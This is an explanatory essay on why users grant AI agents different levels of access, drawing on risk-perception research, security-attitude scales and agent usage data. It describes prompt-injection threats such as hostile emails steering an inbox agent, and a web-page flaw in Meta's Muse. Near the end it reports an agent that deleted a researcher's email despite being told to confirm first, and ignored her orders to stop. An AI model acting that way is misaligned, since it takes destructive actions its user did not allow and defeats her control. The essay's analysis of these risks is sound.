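Starting the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, is already a kind of grant. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)*, a survey of the safety features of agents on the market, describes Comet as proceeding autonomously once the user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. Each agentic request in Perplexity's data therefore came from someone who let the agent act largely unsupervised. But the number of requests doesn't show what the agent could access. Educational courses accounted for 13% of the requests and account management for 7%. Someone who asks the agent for help with fifty quiz questions could expose less than someone who lets it into their bank account once.

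The files people write for their agents give more detail about what early users hand over. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 "skill" files from public GitHub projects. A skill file tells an agent how to carry out a particular kind of task, so writing one takes more commitment than typing a question into a chatbot. They used a language model to measure how similar each file's description was to nearly 18,000 task descriptions in a US government database of occupations, then averaged the scores for each occupation.

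Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Scores rose with pay in occupations requiring a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay in those requiring a master's or more. Lee and colleagues think that highly educated professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may prefer not to write it down for a machine.

The people who publish these skill files are reportedly mostly technically sophisticated early adopters. Without a comparison group of later users, the files can't show whether early users delegate more. The scores also apply to occupations, not to the people who wrote the files, so a programmer may have written a skill for reviewing contracts that no lawyer uses. The scores don't measure permissions either, since a skill for preparing invoices could belong to an agent that can send them or to one that can only save drafts.

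To show that early users grant more, a researcher would have to compare the permissions of early and late starters who use the same product for similar tasks. The two groups would also need similar amounts of practice, since people who started earlier have had longer to change their settings. The comparison could show that late starters grant more. Rogers found that the late majority wait until almost all the uncertainty about an innovation has gone. By the time they start using agents, they may believe the product is safe and accept whatever access it requests.

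Some of the necessary data may already be public. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted one by February 2026. The traces include configuration files, which can list the actions an agent may take without asking the user first. Researchers could compare these lists across projects that adopted agents at different times.

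They would have to interpret the lists carefully, because a user who grants full autonomy may be particularly trusting or, as Robbes and colleagues note, may be a careful developer who relies on a sandbox and extensive tests.

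## Why does the same agent look safe to one person and reckless to another?

Two people can know exactly what an agent's settings allow and still disagree about how dangerous those settings are. Researchers began studying similar disagreements around 1970, when technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides divided the public. They found that people's sense of danger depends on much more than the chance of harm. They mostly asked about things that can kill people, so their findings apply to AI agents only by analogy.

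### Risks people choose

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out which risks Americans would accept by looking at the ones they already lived with. He compared accident deaths from various activities with their estimated benefits, and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

That ratio is doubtful. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. The voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the gap between them depended on where one measured it. Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks, and his estimates of benefit were rough. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another plausible method gave no more than about $100. Even so, Otway and Cohen thought personal control and the chance to avoid a risk were important in whether people accept it.

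Someone who connects an agent to their own inbox has chosen the risk, but the friends whose messages are in it haven't, and neither has an employee whose company connects an agent to staff email. If people tolerate more risk when they choose it, the inbox's owner may find the arrangement reasonable while a friend finds it reckless, even if they agree on how likely a leak is.

Otway and Cohen also objected that accident records show how large a risk was, but not how large people thought it was. Records of agent permissions don't show how large people thought the risk was either.

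### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each one, and others judged the benefits. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable and rated it on nine scales, such as how new it was, how well people could control it and how many people it might kill at once.

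The ratings on these scales mostly reduced to two dimensions. Dread risks are catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risks are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them. In later studies, lack of control also correlated with dread.

The findings held up when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The participants put the 30 items in nearly the same order of risk as the 1978 group (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two dimensions explained their judgements. Both samples were small, but they came from quite different groups of people 35 years apart.

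People sometimes accept risks they consider high. In 2013, study participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, yet on average considered that level of risk about right. Cars and other motor vehicles scored 50, but the participants who had judged the risks wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. Two users could similarly agree on how risky an agent is but disagree about whether to accept that risk.

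None of these studies covered AI agents. The table suggests how an enthusiast and a security professional might each view letting an agent read a personal inbox and send replies.

| Question | Enthusiast | Security professional |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk voluntary? | Yes, the user connected the inbox | Not for the people who wrote the emails |
| Who is in control? | The user, who can disconnect the agent | Partly anyone who can send the user an email |
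| Is it familiar? | It resembles having a human assistant | Attackers are still finding new ways to misuse it |
| Would the user notice harm? | Yes, a clumsy reply or a wrong date is obvious | Perhaps not, if someone quietly copies messages |
| When would harm appear? | Straight away | Possibly months later, when a thief uses what they copied |
| How bad could it get? | One embarrassing email | The loss of every account that resets its password by email |

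The enthusiast finds the risk of giving an agent inbox access familiar and feels little dread about it, while the security professional finds it unfamiliar and dreads it. Neither has the facts wrong, but the enthusiast is thinking about the agent's own mistakes, and the professional is thinking about someone who wants to misuse it.

### When a useful tool seems safer

People's feelings about a technology may also influence how risky they think it is. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits by how much they like it. If they like it, they tend to think it is useful and safe.

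In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each student's passages covered either risks or benefits, but not both.

For all three technologies, students who read about the benefits then judged the technology less risky, on average. One such passage described nuclear power as an almost unlimited source of electricity that doesn't depend on imported oil, and didn't mention safety. Reading that nuclear power had a good safety record also changed how students judged its benefits. Its average benefit score rose from 5.25 to 6.02 out of 10, while its average risk score fell from 7.48 to 6.61.

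Many individuals didn't follow this pattern. The passages changed the intended rating in only about half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. It found the same general pattern, except that learning a technology had few benefits didn't make people think it was riskier. The paper also notes that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. Someone who reads that a technology is useful might instead judge it safer because they reason that competent people must have built it.

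The effect could mislead agent users in particular, because an agent often becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. A user who watches an agent clear 400 emails in ten minutes may conclude that inbox access is safer than they thought, even though they haven't seen how the agent would respond to a malicious email.

Hurrying may make this worse. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 technologies and activities, and gave some of them only about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between their risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference that was only borderline significant. Still, many people answer approval prompts at least as quickly as the hurried students, so they may rely on a general liking for the agent instead of considering the command.

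Kovetz, the security specialist, is an exception because he rates both the benefit and the risk as high. He would love an agent's help but won't give one his email.

### Thinking it will happen to someone else

People can also recognise a danger but believe it mainly threatens others. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Some of them must have been wrong, although any given student may have been right.

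Weinstein suspected that people think of their own advantages and forget that others have them too. In a second experiment, students read lists of reasons other students had given for expecting good or bad outcomes. Afterward, they still rated their own prospects as better than everyone else's, but by a smaller margin.

An agent user may similarly think of their strong password, their backups and their habit of checking the agent's work, without considering that many people whose agents went wrong took the same precautions. The bias also tends to be stronger for misfortunes people believe they can control, and an agent with a stop button can feel very controllable. A confident user may still be right. The security engineer who connects her real inbox because she expects to notice problems might be better at noticing them than most people.

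### What OpenClaw users intend to do

In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) analysed March 2026 survey answers from 436 people who had used OpenClaw. The survey covered both risks and benefits, and respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks" and "I intend to continue using OpenClaw in the future".

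Du used structural equation modelling, which estimates the strength of several assumed links at once. In this model, people who see a relative advantage in OpenClaw form a more favourable attitude towards it, which makes them want to keep using it. People who perceive more risk distrust it more, which makes them less keen to continue.

| Link in the model | Strength |
|---|---|
| Relative advantage → favourable attitude | 0.32 |
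| Favourable attitude → intention to continue | 0.49 |
| Perceived risk → distrust | 0.28 |
| Distrust → intention to continue | −0.22 |

Among these users, expected benefit affects the intention to continue using OpenClaw more than perceived risk does. Multiplying the strengths along each path gives its overall effect, which is about 0.16 for relative advantage and about −0.06 for perceived risk. If one user rates OpenClaw's advantage one standard deviation higher than another does, the model predicts that the first user's intention to continue will be 0.16 standard deviations higher. The same difference in perceived risk lowers the predicted intention by only 0.06 standard deviations.

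People who saw a larger advantage also tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.30). The affect heuristic predicts this, but experience could also explain it, since someone whose agent has worked well has reason to think it is both more useful and less risky.

Du surveyed each person only once, so the results can't show that these beliefs cause the intentions. Users may have decided to keep using OpenClaw first and become less worried afterwards. Some of the links may also come from similar wording in the survey statements. For example, one statement about risk was that relying on OpenClaw could lead to unexpected problems, and one about distrust was "I feel uneasy about depending on OpenClaw to perform tasks".

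Only people who had already used OpenClaw could take part, so the sample also excludes anyone who had avoided it because of the risk. More than half of the participants were under 30, and 59% had a postgraduate degree.

Du didn't ask respondents what their agents could access. Someone who runs OpenClaw on an empty laptop and someone who has connected it to their bank could both strongly agree that they intend to continue using it. A worried user might also keep the agent but restrict it to one folder. If many people did this, perceived risk would have little effect on their intention to use OpenClaw but a large effect on the permissions they grant. A survey of intentions can indicate who wants to keep using a product, but not how much access they give it.

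### Fifty good runs and one attacker

Users often judge an agent by its past runs. If the last fifty went well, they expect the next one to go well too. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets a date wrong in one run out of ten has only about a 0.5% chance of completing fifty runs without that mistake, so a clean record is good evidence that it makes such mistakes less often than that.

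Security professionals tend to start from the worst thing an attacker could do with the agent's access. They ask who can put text in front of the agent, what it can read, and where it can send what it reads. If an agent has full use of an inbox, anyone with the email address can send it text, and it can read every message, including password-reset links, and send the contents anywhere. Fifty good runs don't change this, and they may have gone well only because nobody has attacked the agent yet.

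A small daily risk adds up over a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's access creates a 1-in-5,000 chance each day that its user will lose their email account. The chance of getting through one day safely is 0.9998. If the risk is the same every day and each day is independent of the others, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.9998^365, or about 0.93, so the user has about a 7% chance of losing the account within a year.

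Out of 1,000 such users, about 70 would lose their accounts in a year. Most of the other 930 could truthfully say that they had used the agent every day without trouble, and they might reasonably wonder why security professionals were so worried.

Users can learn little about a very small risk from their own experience. Someone who runs the agent once a day has a 99% chance of going fifty days without an incident if the daily risk is 1 in 5,000, and a 90% chance if it is 1 in 500. After fifty days without an incident, the user can rule out only a daily risk above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 5,000 with the same confidence would take about 15,000 such days, or 41 years.

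Real attacks are even harder to predict from a clean record because they aren't independent. An attacker who finds a trick that works on one agent can try it on thousands of users the same day. Before Meta fixed the flaws that let a malicious web page expose private chats with Muse, a user with months of good results was as vulnerable as one who had just installed it.

Users can still be right to grant access despite the risk. Suppose the agent saves its user ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, and recovering from the loss of the account would take 40 hours. With a 7% chance of that loss each year, the user would lose less than three hours a year on average, so the agent would be well worth using. This changes if the thief could use the inbox to get into a savings account, or if the messages contain someone else's medical history. People who agree on the 7% can still disagree about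 access because they have different losses in mind.

### Do experts see the risk better?

Earlier research found that experts and the public judged risk differently, but the experts were often less worried. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that League of Women Voters members and students had ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of annual deaths from each technology, while the public also considered factors such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

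Many security professionals worry more about AI agents than ordinary users do. Risk assessors judging nuclear power could consult death statistics, but nobody has a comparable count of accounts lost through AI agents. Security professionals therefore have to reason from what an attacker could do, so they give weight to the possible catastrophe, much as the public did with nuclear power.

Security-minded users have good reasons to be cautious about an agent. They know about kinds of attack that most users have never heard of, and they know that a theft can go unnoticed, so a lack of complaints doesn't reassure them. An ordinary user can't easily learn these things from an agent that seems to be working.

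But experts can also give too much weight to the dangers they are trained to find. Security professionals spend their days investigating break-ins and rarely hear from people whose agents worked as intended. Their employers may blame them for a breach but are unlikely to thank them for the time an agent saved a colleague. Showing that an attack is possible doesn't show that it is common. A terrible worst case is also not enough reason to reject a useful tool, since almost every useful thing has one, including the cars that security professionals drive to work.

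*Risk Within Reason*, an article on how society manages threats to life and health, partly supports each side. It argues that people often give too much weight to unlikely but vivid dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and that they make too little effort to reduce voluntary risks, such as those from driving and diet. Giving an agent access to an inbox is a voluntary risk from a new technology, so a reader could use the article to call the professionals alarmist or the users complacent.

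Expertise also doesn't settle which losses matter most. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) considered the public's view of risk reasonable, and richer than that of most experts. A security professional can explain better than most users how an attacker would get into an inbox, but the user knows better what is in it, how much they need the help, and how they would feel if a stranger read it.

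Experts' advice is therefore most useful on what an attacker could do, and less useful on how often attacks happen or whether the benefit justifies the risk. For some permissions, the frequency of attacks hardly matters. If an agent still has access to a bank account it hasn't needed for months, its user loses nothing by disconnecting the account, so disconnecting it makes sense even if the chance of theft is tiny.

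## Do people who care about security really grant less?

There is little evidence that people who worry about security give an agent less access than people who don't. Scores on security questionnaires only weakly predict the ordinary precautions people take, and no published study appears to have compared those scores with the permissions people have actually set for an agent. The available evidence comes from imagined agents, interviews and Reddit posts, and some of it suggests that careful users grant a different kind of access, not simply less.

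### Measuring how much someone cares

In *Scaling the security wall*, Egelman and Peer (2015) turned the advice that experts most often give computer users into questions about how closely people say they follow it. They tested versions of the questions on 3,619 people and settled on 16 items, now known as the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS). The items cover choosing passwords, locking devices, installing updates and staying alert to danger, for example by checking a link before clicking it.

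SeBIS measures what people say they do or intend to do. *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)* (Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong, 2019) introduces a scale meant to measure the attitude behind those intentions. Respondents rate six statements, such as "I often am interested in articles about security threats", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

One of the six statements is that the respondent is extremely knowledgeable about keeping their data and accounts safe. An SA-6 score therefore reflects both people's attitude to security and their opinion of their own expertise. A professional who knows how many attacks she couldn't stop may score lower on this statement than a confident hobbyist.

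A high score can also result from past security breaches. People who had often been victims of a breach averaged 4.13, compared with 3.56 for those who had rarely or never been. Some high scorers may have become careful only after a breach, and others may have more accounts worth attacking.

### From answers to actions

People's answers have some connection with their behaviour. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior ever follows intention?*, tested each part of SeBIS against a matching behaviour. People who scored high on alertness were better at recognising a phishing website, which imitates a real one to steal passwords. High scorers on the other parts chose passwords that were harder to crack, installed updates and locked their phones.

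These were favourable tests because each behaviour closely resembled the questions. For example, someone who says they install updates ought to do so. But none of the four parts of SeBIS covers how much to let software do on one's behalf.

SA-6 scores correlated at about 0.40 with the number and kind of precautions people remembered taking in the past week. That accounts for 16% of the variation in reported precautions, and the same people reported both measures. *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* (Sawaya, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later researchers found SA-6 scores didn't predict who would start using a password-strength meter or opt out of online tracking.

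Sawaya and colleagues suspected that the existing questionnaires were too narrow, so they wrote a 20-item one that covers more kinds of precaution. They used it and SeBIS to predict three behaviours, checking people's answers against browsing records or the details a browser gives about the computer. Their models also included age, education, income, gender and technical background.

| Behaviour | Accuracy with SeBIS | Accuracy with the longer questionnaire |
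|---|---|---|
| Using a separate browser or profile for online studies | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Clearing the browsing history | 62.6% | 69.1% |
| Running a version of macOS that still gets security updates | 51.1% | 57.3% |

The accuracy figure is the chance that the model correctly ranks two people, one who takes the precaution and one who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. With SeBIS, the model predicted updating barely better than guessing would, although updating is one of the four things the scale covers.

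Using a separate browser is the closest of these behaviours to running an agent in a sandbox, since both keep a risky activity away from everything else. Even the longer questionnaire ranked people correctly only about two-thirds of the time. For both browsing behaviours, age was a stronger predictor in the model than any single part of the questionnaire.

If permissions are about as hard to predict as these precautions, an attitude score would be little help in predicting what any one user grants. It could still reveal an average difference across thousands of people.

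### Why a worried person may do nothing

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain when frightening health messages change what people do. Security researchers have since borrowed it. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that people protect themselves according to how they judge both the threat and their ability to cope with it.

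Judging the threat means weighing how bad and how likely the harm is against the rewards of carrying on as before. Judging one's ability to cope means asking whether a precaution works, whether one could manage it, and how much time, effort or money it would take. A person may take the threat very seriously and still take no precautions if they see none that are both effective and manageable.

Two people who are equally afraid of what an agent might do could therefore behave differently. They may also prefer one precaution to another.

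| Question | Giving the agent its own computer | Answering every approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | It protects files on the main computer, but not accounts the user connects | Only if the user recognises the dangerous request |
| Could I manage it? | Not easily, for someone who has never set up a server | Clicking is easy, but judging a command takes knowledge |
| What does it cost? | Money and an evening, mostly at the start | A few seconds and an interruption each time |

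In their study of OpenClaw posts on Reddit, Ma and colleagues quote a user who understood both the threat and the remedies. The user counted 14 published security flaws since OpenClaw's launch, eight of them critical, and said that by default anyone who found the machine's internet address could take control of the agent. The user then listed four remedies, including sandbox mode and a list of forbidden tools. Another owner could be just as alarmed but not know how to apply any of them.

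The time a precaution takes can also be a good reason to skip it. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often being rational. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but only those who would otherwise have become victims benefit. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim loses ten hours. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

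The same calculation applies to the illustrative agent user, who has a 7% chance each year of losing an email account. The expected loss is 2.8 hours a year, or about 28 seconds a day. If reading a prompt carefully takes ten seconds, it is worth the time only if there are fewer than three prompts a day and reading them prevents every loss. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the planted dangerous command less than 14% of the time. At that rate, prompts would prevent about four seconds of expected loss a day.

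A precaution that the user sets up once does better in this calculation. Creating a separate email address for the agent might take half an hour, and if it prevented the loss, the user would recover that time in just over two months. But an agent with its own address can't tidy its user's inbox.

Herley's argument assumes that the harm is modest and falls on the person who decides. It is weaker when a leaked inbox exposes a friend's medical history, because the user doesn't count the friend's loss. It also requires a figure for how often attacks succeed, which nobody has for agents.

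### Experts don't just do more

An older study suggests that security experts take some precautions more often than other people do and some less often, so they may not restrict agents more in every way. In *"...no one can hack my mind"* (2015), Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo asked 231 security experts and 294 other internet users for the most important things they did to stay safe online. Experts mentioned installing updates more often (35%, against 2% of the others) but antivirus software less often (7%, against 42%). About 73% of the experts used a password manager for at least some accounts, compared with 24% of the others.

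A password manager takes some effort to set up, but then its owner no longer has to remember dozens of passwords, and updates can install themselves. Non-experts more often named precautions that need constant attention, such as visiting only websites they already knew. This is only a tendency, since experts also favoured two-factor authentication, which adds a step to logging in. But the tendency makes it plausible that an expert would rather spend an evening limiting what an agent can reach than watch it work.

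Most people have practiced granting permissions on phones, and early research on how they did it was discouraging. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed all the permissions an app requested during installation, and users had to accept them all or forgo the app. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

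Android's permission screens have changed a lot since then, so these percentages can't be applied to phones today. But the two findings do distinguish paying attention to a request from understanding it. A person who cares about security may be among the few who read a request and still not know what they are agreeing to. This may be true of the developers who allow every Python command so that their tests can run.

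### Privacy worries and an imagined assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, addressed the question more directly by asking people about an agent's permissions. They recruited 205 Americans online and analyzed 203 responses. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. For each of 20 pieces of data, they chose whether the assistant should always share it, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it. In five of the 20 decisions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

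Participants who considered themselves more privacy-conscious chose "never share" more often. But those with a medium level of privacy consciousness chose "always share" less often than those with a high level. Wu and colleagues show these differences in a chart but give no single measure of their size. Privacy consciousness is also not quite the same as a security attitude, since someone may fear what a company will do with their data but think little about thieves.

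Participants also said which areas of life concerned them most. The table shows their answers about data the assistant needed. The figures for everyone include the people who were concerned about an area.

| Area | "Always share", everyone | "Always share", people concerned about the area | "Never share", everyone | "Never share", people concerned about the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 36.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
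| Shopping | 32.2% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 13.9% |
| Social life | 30.4% | 33.6% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 44.6% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| All eight areas | 33.8% | 29.2% | 10.7% | 10.8% |

Overall, people who were concerned about an area chose "always share" somewhat less often, but chose "never share" about as often. People who worried about travel data mostly chose the middle options. They asked to be consulted next time in about 76% of their answers, compared with about 54% for everyone. For finance, worry made no difference to "always share", perhaps because people are careful with financial data whether or not they call it a concern.

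Participants' beliefs about what the assistant needed made a larger difference. They withheld unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but only about 22% of the time when they thought it was necessary. This comparison mixes different people and different data, so the misunderstanding may not be the whole cause. Still, it suggests that worried people will share too much if they misjudge what a task requires.

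The study probably makes people look more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues asked about privacy before the decisions to put participants in a cautious frame of mind, and every decision came with a warning that the assistant might collect too much data. Choosing "Ask me next time" also had no downside for participants, because they were never asked again.

Flemings and Annavaram later reused some of these answers along with those from four other studies of privacy and chatbots, covering 1,000 people in all. They gave nine language models a description of each person and had the models predict the person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. A person's stated privacy attitudes were often not the most useful part of the description, and people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. This is only indirect evidence that attitudes are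 a poor guide, because the wrong predictions may reflect the models' limitations. The answers were also mostly statements about what people would do or usually do, which makes the low score more striking.

Other studies have the same limitation. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), participants judged situations in which an AI agent or a human assistant shared information for someone, then answered 12 questions about their need for privacy. None of them had to connect an account. Anthropic has records of what Claude Code users allow but hasn't published data on their attitudes to security, while Du asked OpenClaw users about perceived risk but not about access. A researcher could measure both attitudes and permissions fairly easily by giving agent users the six SA-6 statements and asking them to upload their settings file.

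### Tight limits, then few prompts

Measuring how much a person allows may miss the effect of caring about security. A careful user, like the security engineer with the spare laptop, might strictly limit what the agent can reach, then let it work within those limits with few interruptions. Someone less careful might give it full access to their everyday computer and rely on approval prompts.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. It fits Herley's arithmetic, since setting a limit takes effort once, while answering prompts takes effort every day. It also fits how security professionals think about agents, because a limit on what an agent can reach still holds when an attacker has taken control of the agent and the user isn't paying attention.

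Ma and colleagues found that when OpenClaw users wrote about risk in connection with what the agent could reach, they usually meant access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. They treated this access as something they had settled when they installed the agent. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented cloud server "to avoid it having access to my files". In this group, posts about useful work tended to come from people who had set such limits beforehand.

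People's comments about permission prompts also fit this pattern. One user complained that a Mac Mini kept showing prompts for things they had already requested, and wondered whether they had set it up wrong. Another kept a single rule for an agent that contacted people on the user's behalf: "nothing sends without a human".

This evidence is suggestive at best. The description of risk as access is based on 20 excerpts from the 719 posts that a language model put in that category. Only one of the quoted posts mentions a separate machine. Nobody measured the posters' attitudes to security, and the person with the cloud server may not be someone who dislikes prompts. Other users in the same collection kept giving their agents more access. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card with access to capital".

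Programmers give similar accounts. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how coding assistants affect developers' awareness of security, describes one developer who was alarmed to realise mid-session that the agent could run scripts on his machine. Several participants said they restricted their agents because they worried about unintended actions. They had developed these habits without guidance from their employers. Concern does seem to lead these developers to grant less access, although their behaviour is self-reported.

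Some designers have built the pattern into a product. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changing certain files there could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The designers chose these rules after trying out the system, which shows that the arrangement is workable but not that security-minded users would choose it.

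The best evidence against the idea that security-minded people grant less comes from people who chose rules for an imagined or simulated agent. In Wu and colleagues' study, those who worried about travel data asked for more prompts. In Yan's simulated day, only 16 of the 140 rules were "never". Ten people set one for private information, and those rules automatically blocked all 20 attempts to read their bank records and private messages. The other six covered spending, sending and deleting.

 

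People may want an agent to ask for permission when they imagine using one, then change their minds after a week of being asked. That would reconcile these results with the complaints on Reddit. It would also mean that people come to prefer tight limits and few prompts because they use agents, not because they care about security.

People may also run an agent on a separate machine for reasons other than security. A cloud server keeps running when its owner closes the laptop, and a developer may already be paying for one. To test the idea properly, a researcher would need to record what each user's agent can reach separately from how many prompts the user answers. If the idea is right, people with high security scores should connect fewer accounts and use more sandboxes than low scorers with the same amount of practice, but they shouldn't answer more prompts.

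### Does a sandbox make people careless?

Limiting an agent's reach could also change how people behave within those limits. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when you feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), a study of the seat belts and other devices that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths, because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

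Leon Robertson argued in 1977 that Peltzman had specified his statistical model badly, for example in how it treated different kinds of vehicle. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied mandatory seat belt laws in the United States. They found that the laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that belted drivers put other people in more danger. Drivers may still compensate a little, but Peltzman's claim that this compensation cancels out the whole benefit has not held up well.

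The developers who told Salerno and colleagues that they pay less attention to prompts in a controlled environment may be compensating in this way. This can be sensible. If a sandbox prevents 90% of the damage from a bad action, and its owner relaxes so much that five times as many bad actions get through, the expected damage is still half what it was before.

The calculation changes for anything the sandbox doesn't cover. If the user has connected a real email account to the sandboxed agent, five times as many bad emails may go out, and the sandbox won't reduce the harm they do. Like Peltzman's pedestrians, the recipients bear more of the risk without getting any of the protection.

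Yan's experiment may show risk compensation. People who had written their own rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who judged every action without rules approved 40.3%. The first group may have felt that they had already made the important decisions.

Part of the gap could arise because the rule-writers who chose "never" didn't see the prompts, which left a more willing group to answer them. But that can't explain all of it. For a $25 airport lounge pass, 19 of the 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt approved the purchase, compared with 11 of the 34 people without rules. Even if the other four rule-writers had all refused, the group's approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% for people without rules.

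However, the rule-writers didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the others, though one would expect them to if their rules had reassured them. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rules also weren't a sandbox, and no one seems to have tested whether the same person approves more when they know the agent is in one.

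### The researcher who told her agent to ask first

Yan opens the paper with a case that counts against a simple link between concern about risk and caution in granting permissions. An AI safety researcher connected an open-source agent to her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her messages anyway and didn't stop when she ordered it to.

Her job was to think about how AI systems go wrong, and she still gave one the power to delete her email. AI safety is a different field from computer security, so she may not have known much about how attackers break in. But no attacker was involved. The agent failed to follow an instruction, which is the kind of failure AI safety researchers study.

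One case can't show how such researchers usually behave, and this one became known because it went wrong and because of who she was. But it does show how a cautious intention can differ from the permission a person grants. She could truthfully have said in a survey that she required the agent to ask before acting, but that requirement was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore or misapply. With an enforced approval prompt, the software around the model holds the action back until the user answers, so the model can't skip the check.

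The same weakness may affect other careful users. Before starting work, one participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* wrote a configuration file to constrain the agent, and felt more confident about reviewing the results. If such a file contains only instructions for the model, its author has less protection than they think.

The researcher could have given the agent permission to read her messages but not delete them. It could then have listed the emails to remove, and she would have had to delete them herself.

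## Is it the kind of person or the amount of experience?

Experienced Claude Code users let it do more without asking than newcomers do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those who have reached 750 sessions choose it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They stop it partway through about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

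These figures compare everybody's early sessions with the later sessions of only those who got that far, so the apparent effect of experience may instead reflect how those people differed from the start. A stable trait such as security attitude can't explain why one person would grant more in January than in October, but the figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether that happened.

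The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Someone who works with the agent all day could keep up that pace. Anthropic later reported that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, enough for five daily sessions of about 34 minutes. But someone who opens it once a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions.

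The cut-off also excludes Claude Code's first users, who started in early 2025. Everyone in the figures joined within the same five months, so early adoption explains little of the rise.

### Earned trust or different work

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that users build up trust. Someone who has watched an agent do fifty jobs well has reason to stop checking each step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they step back after an agent has performed reliably, and 57% were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation.

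Part of the rise may come from people finding the settings. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so even a newcomer who wanted no prompts had to learn how to turn them off.

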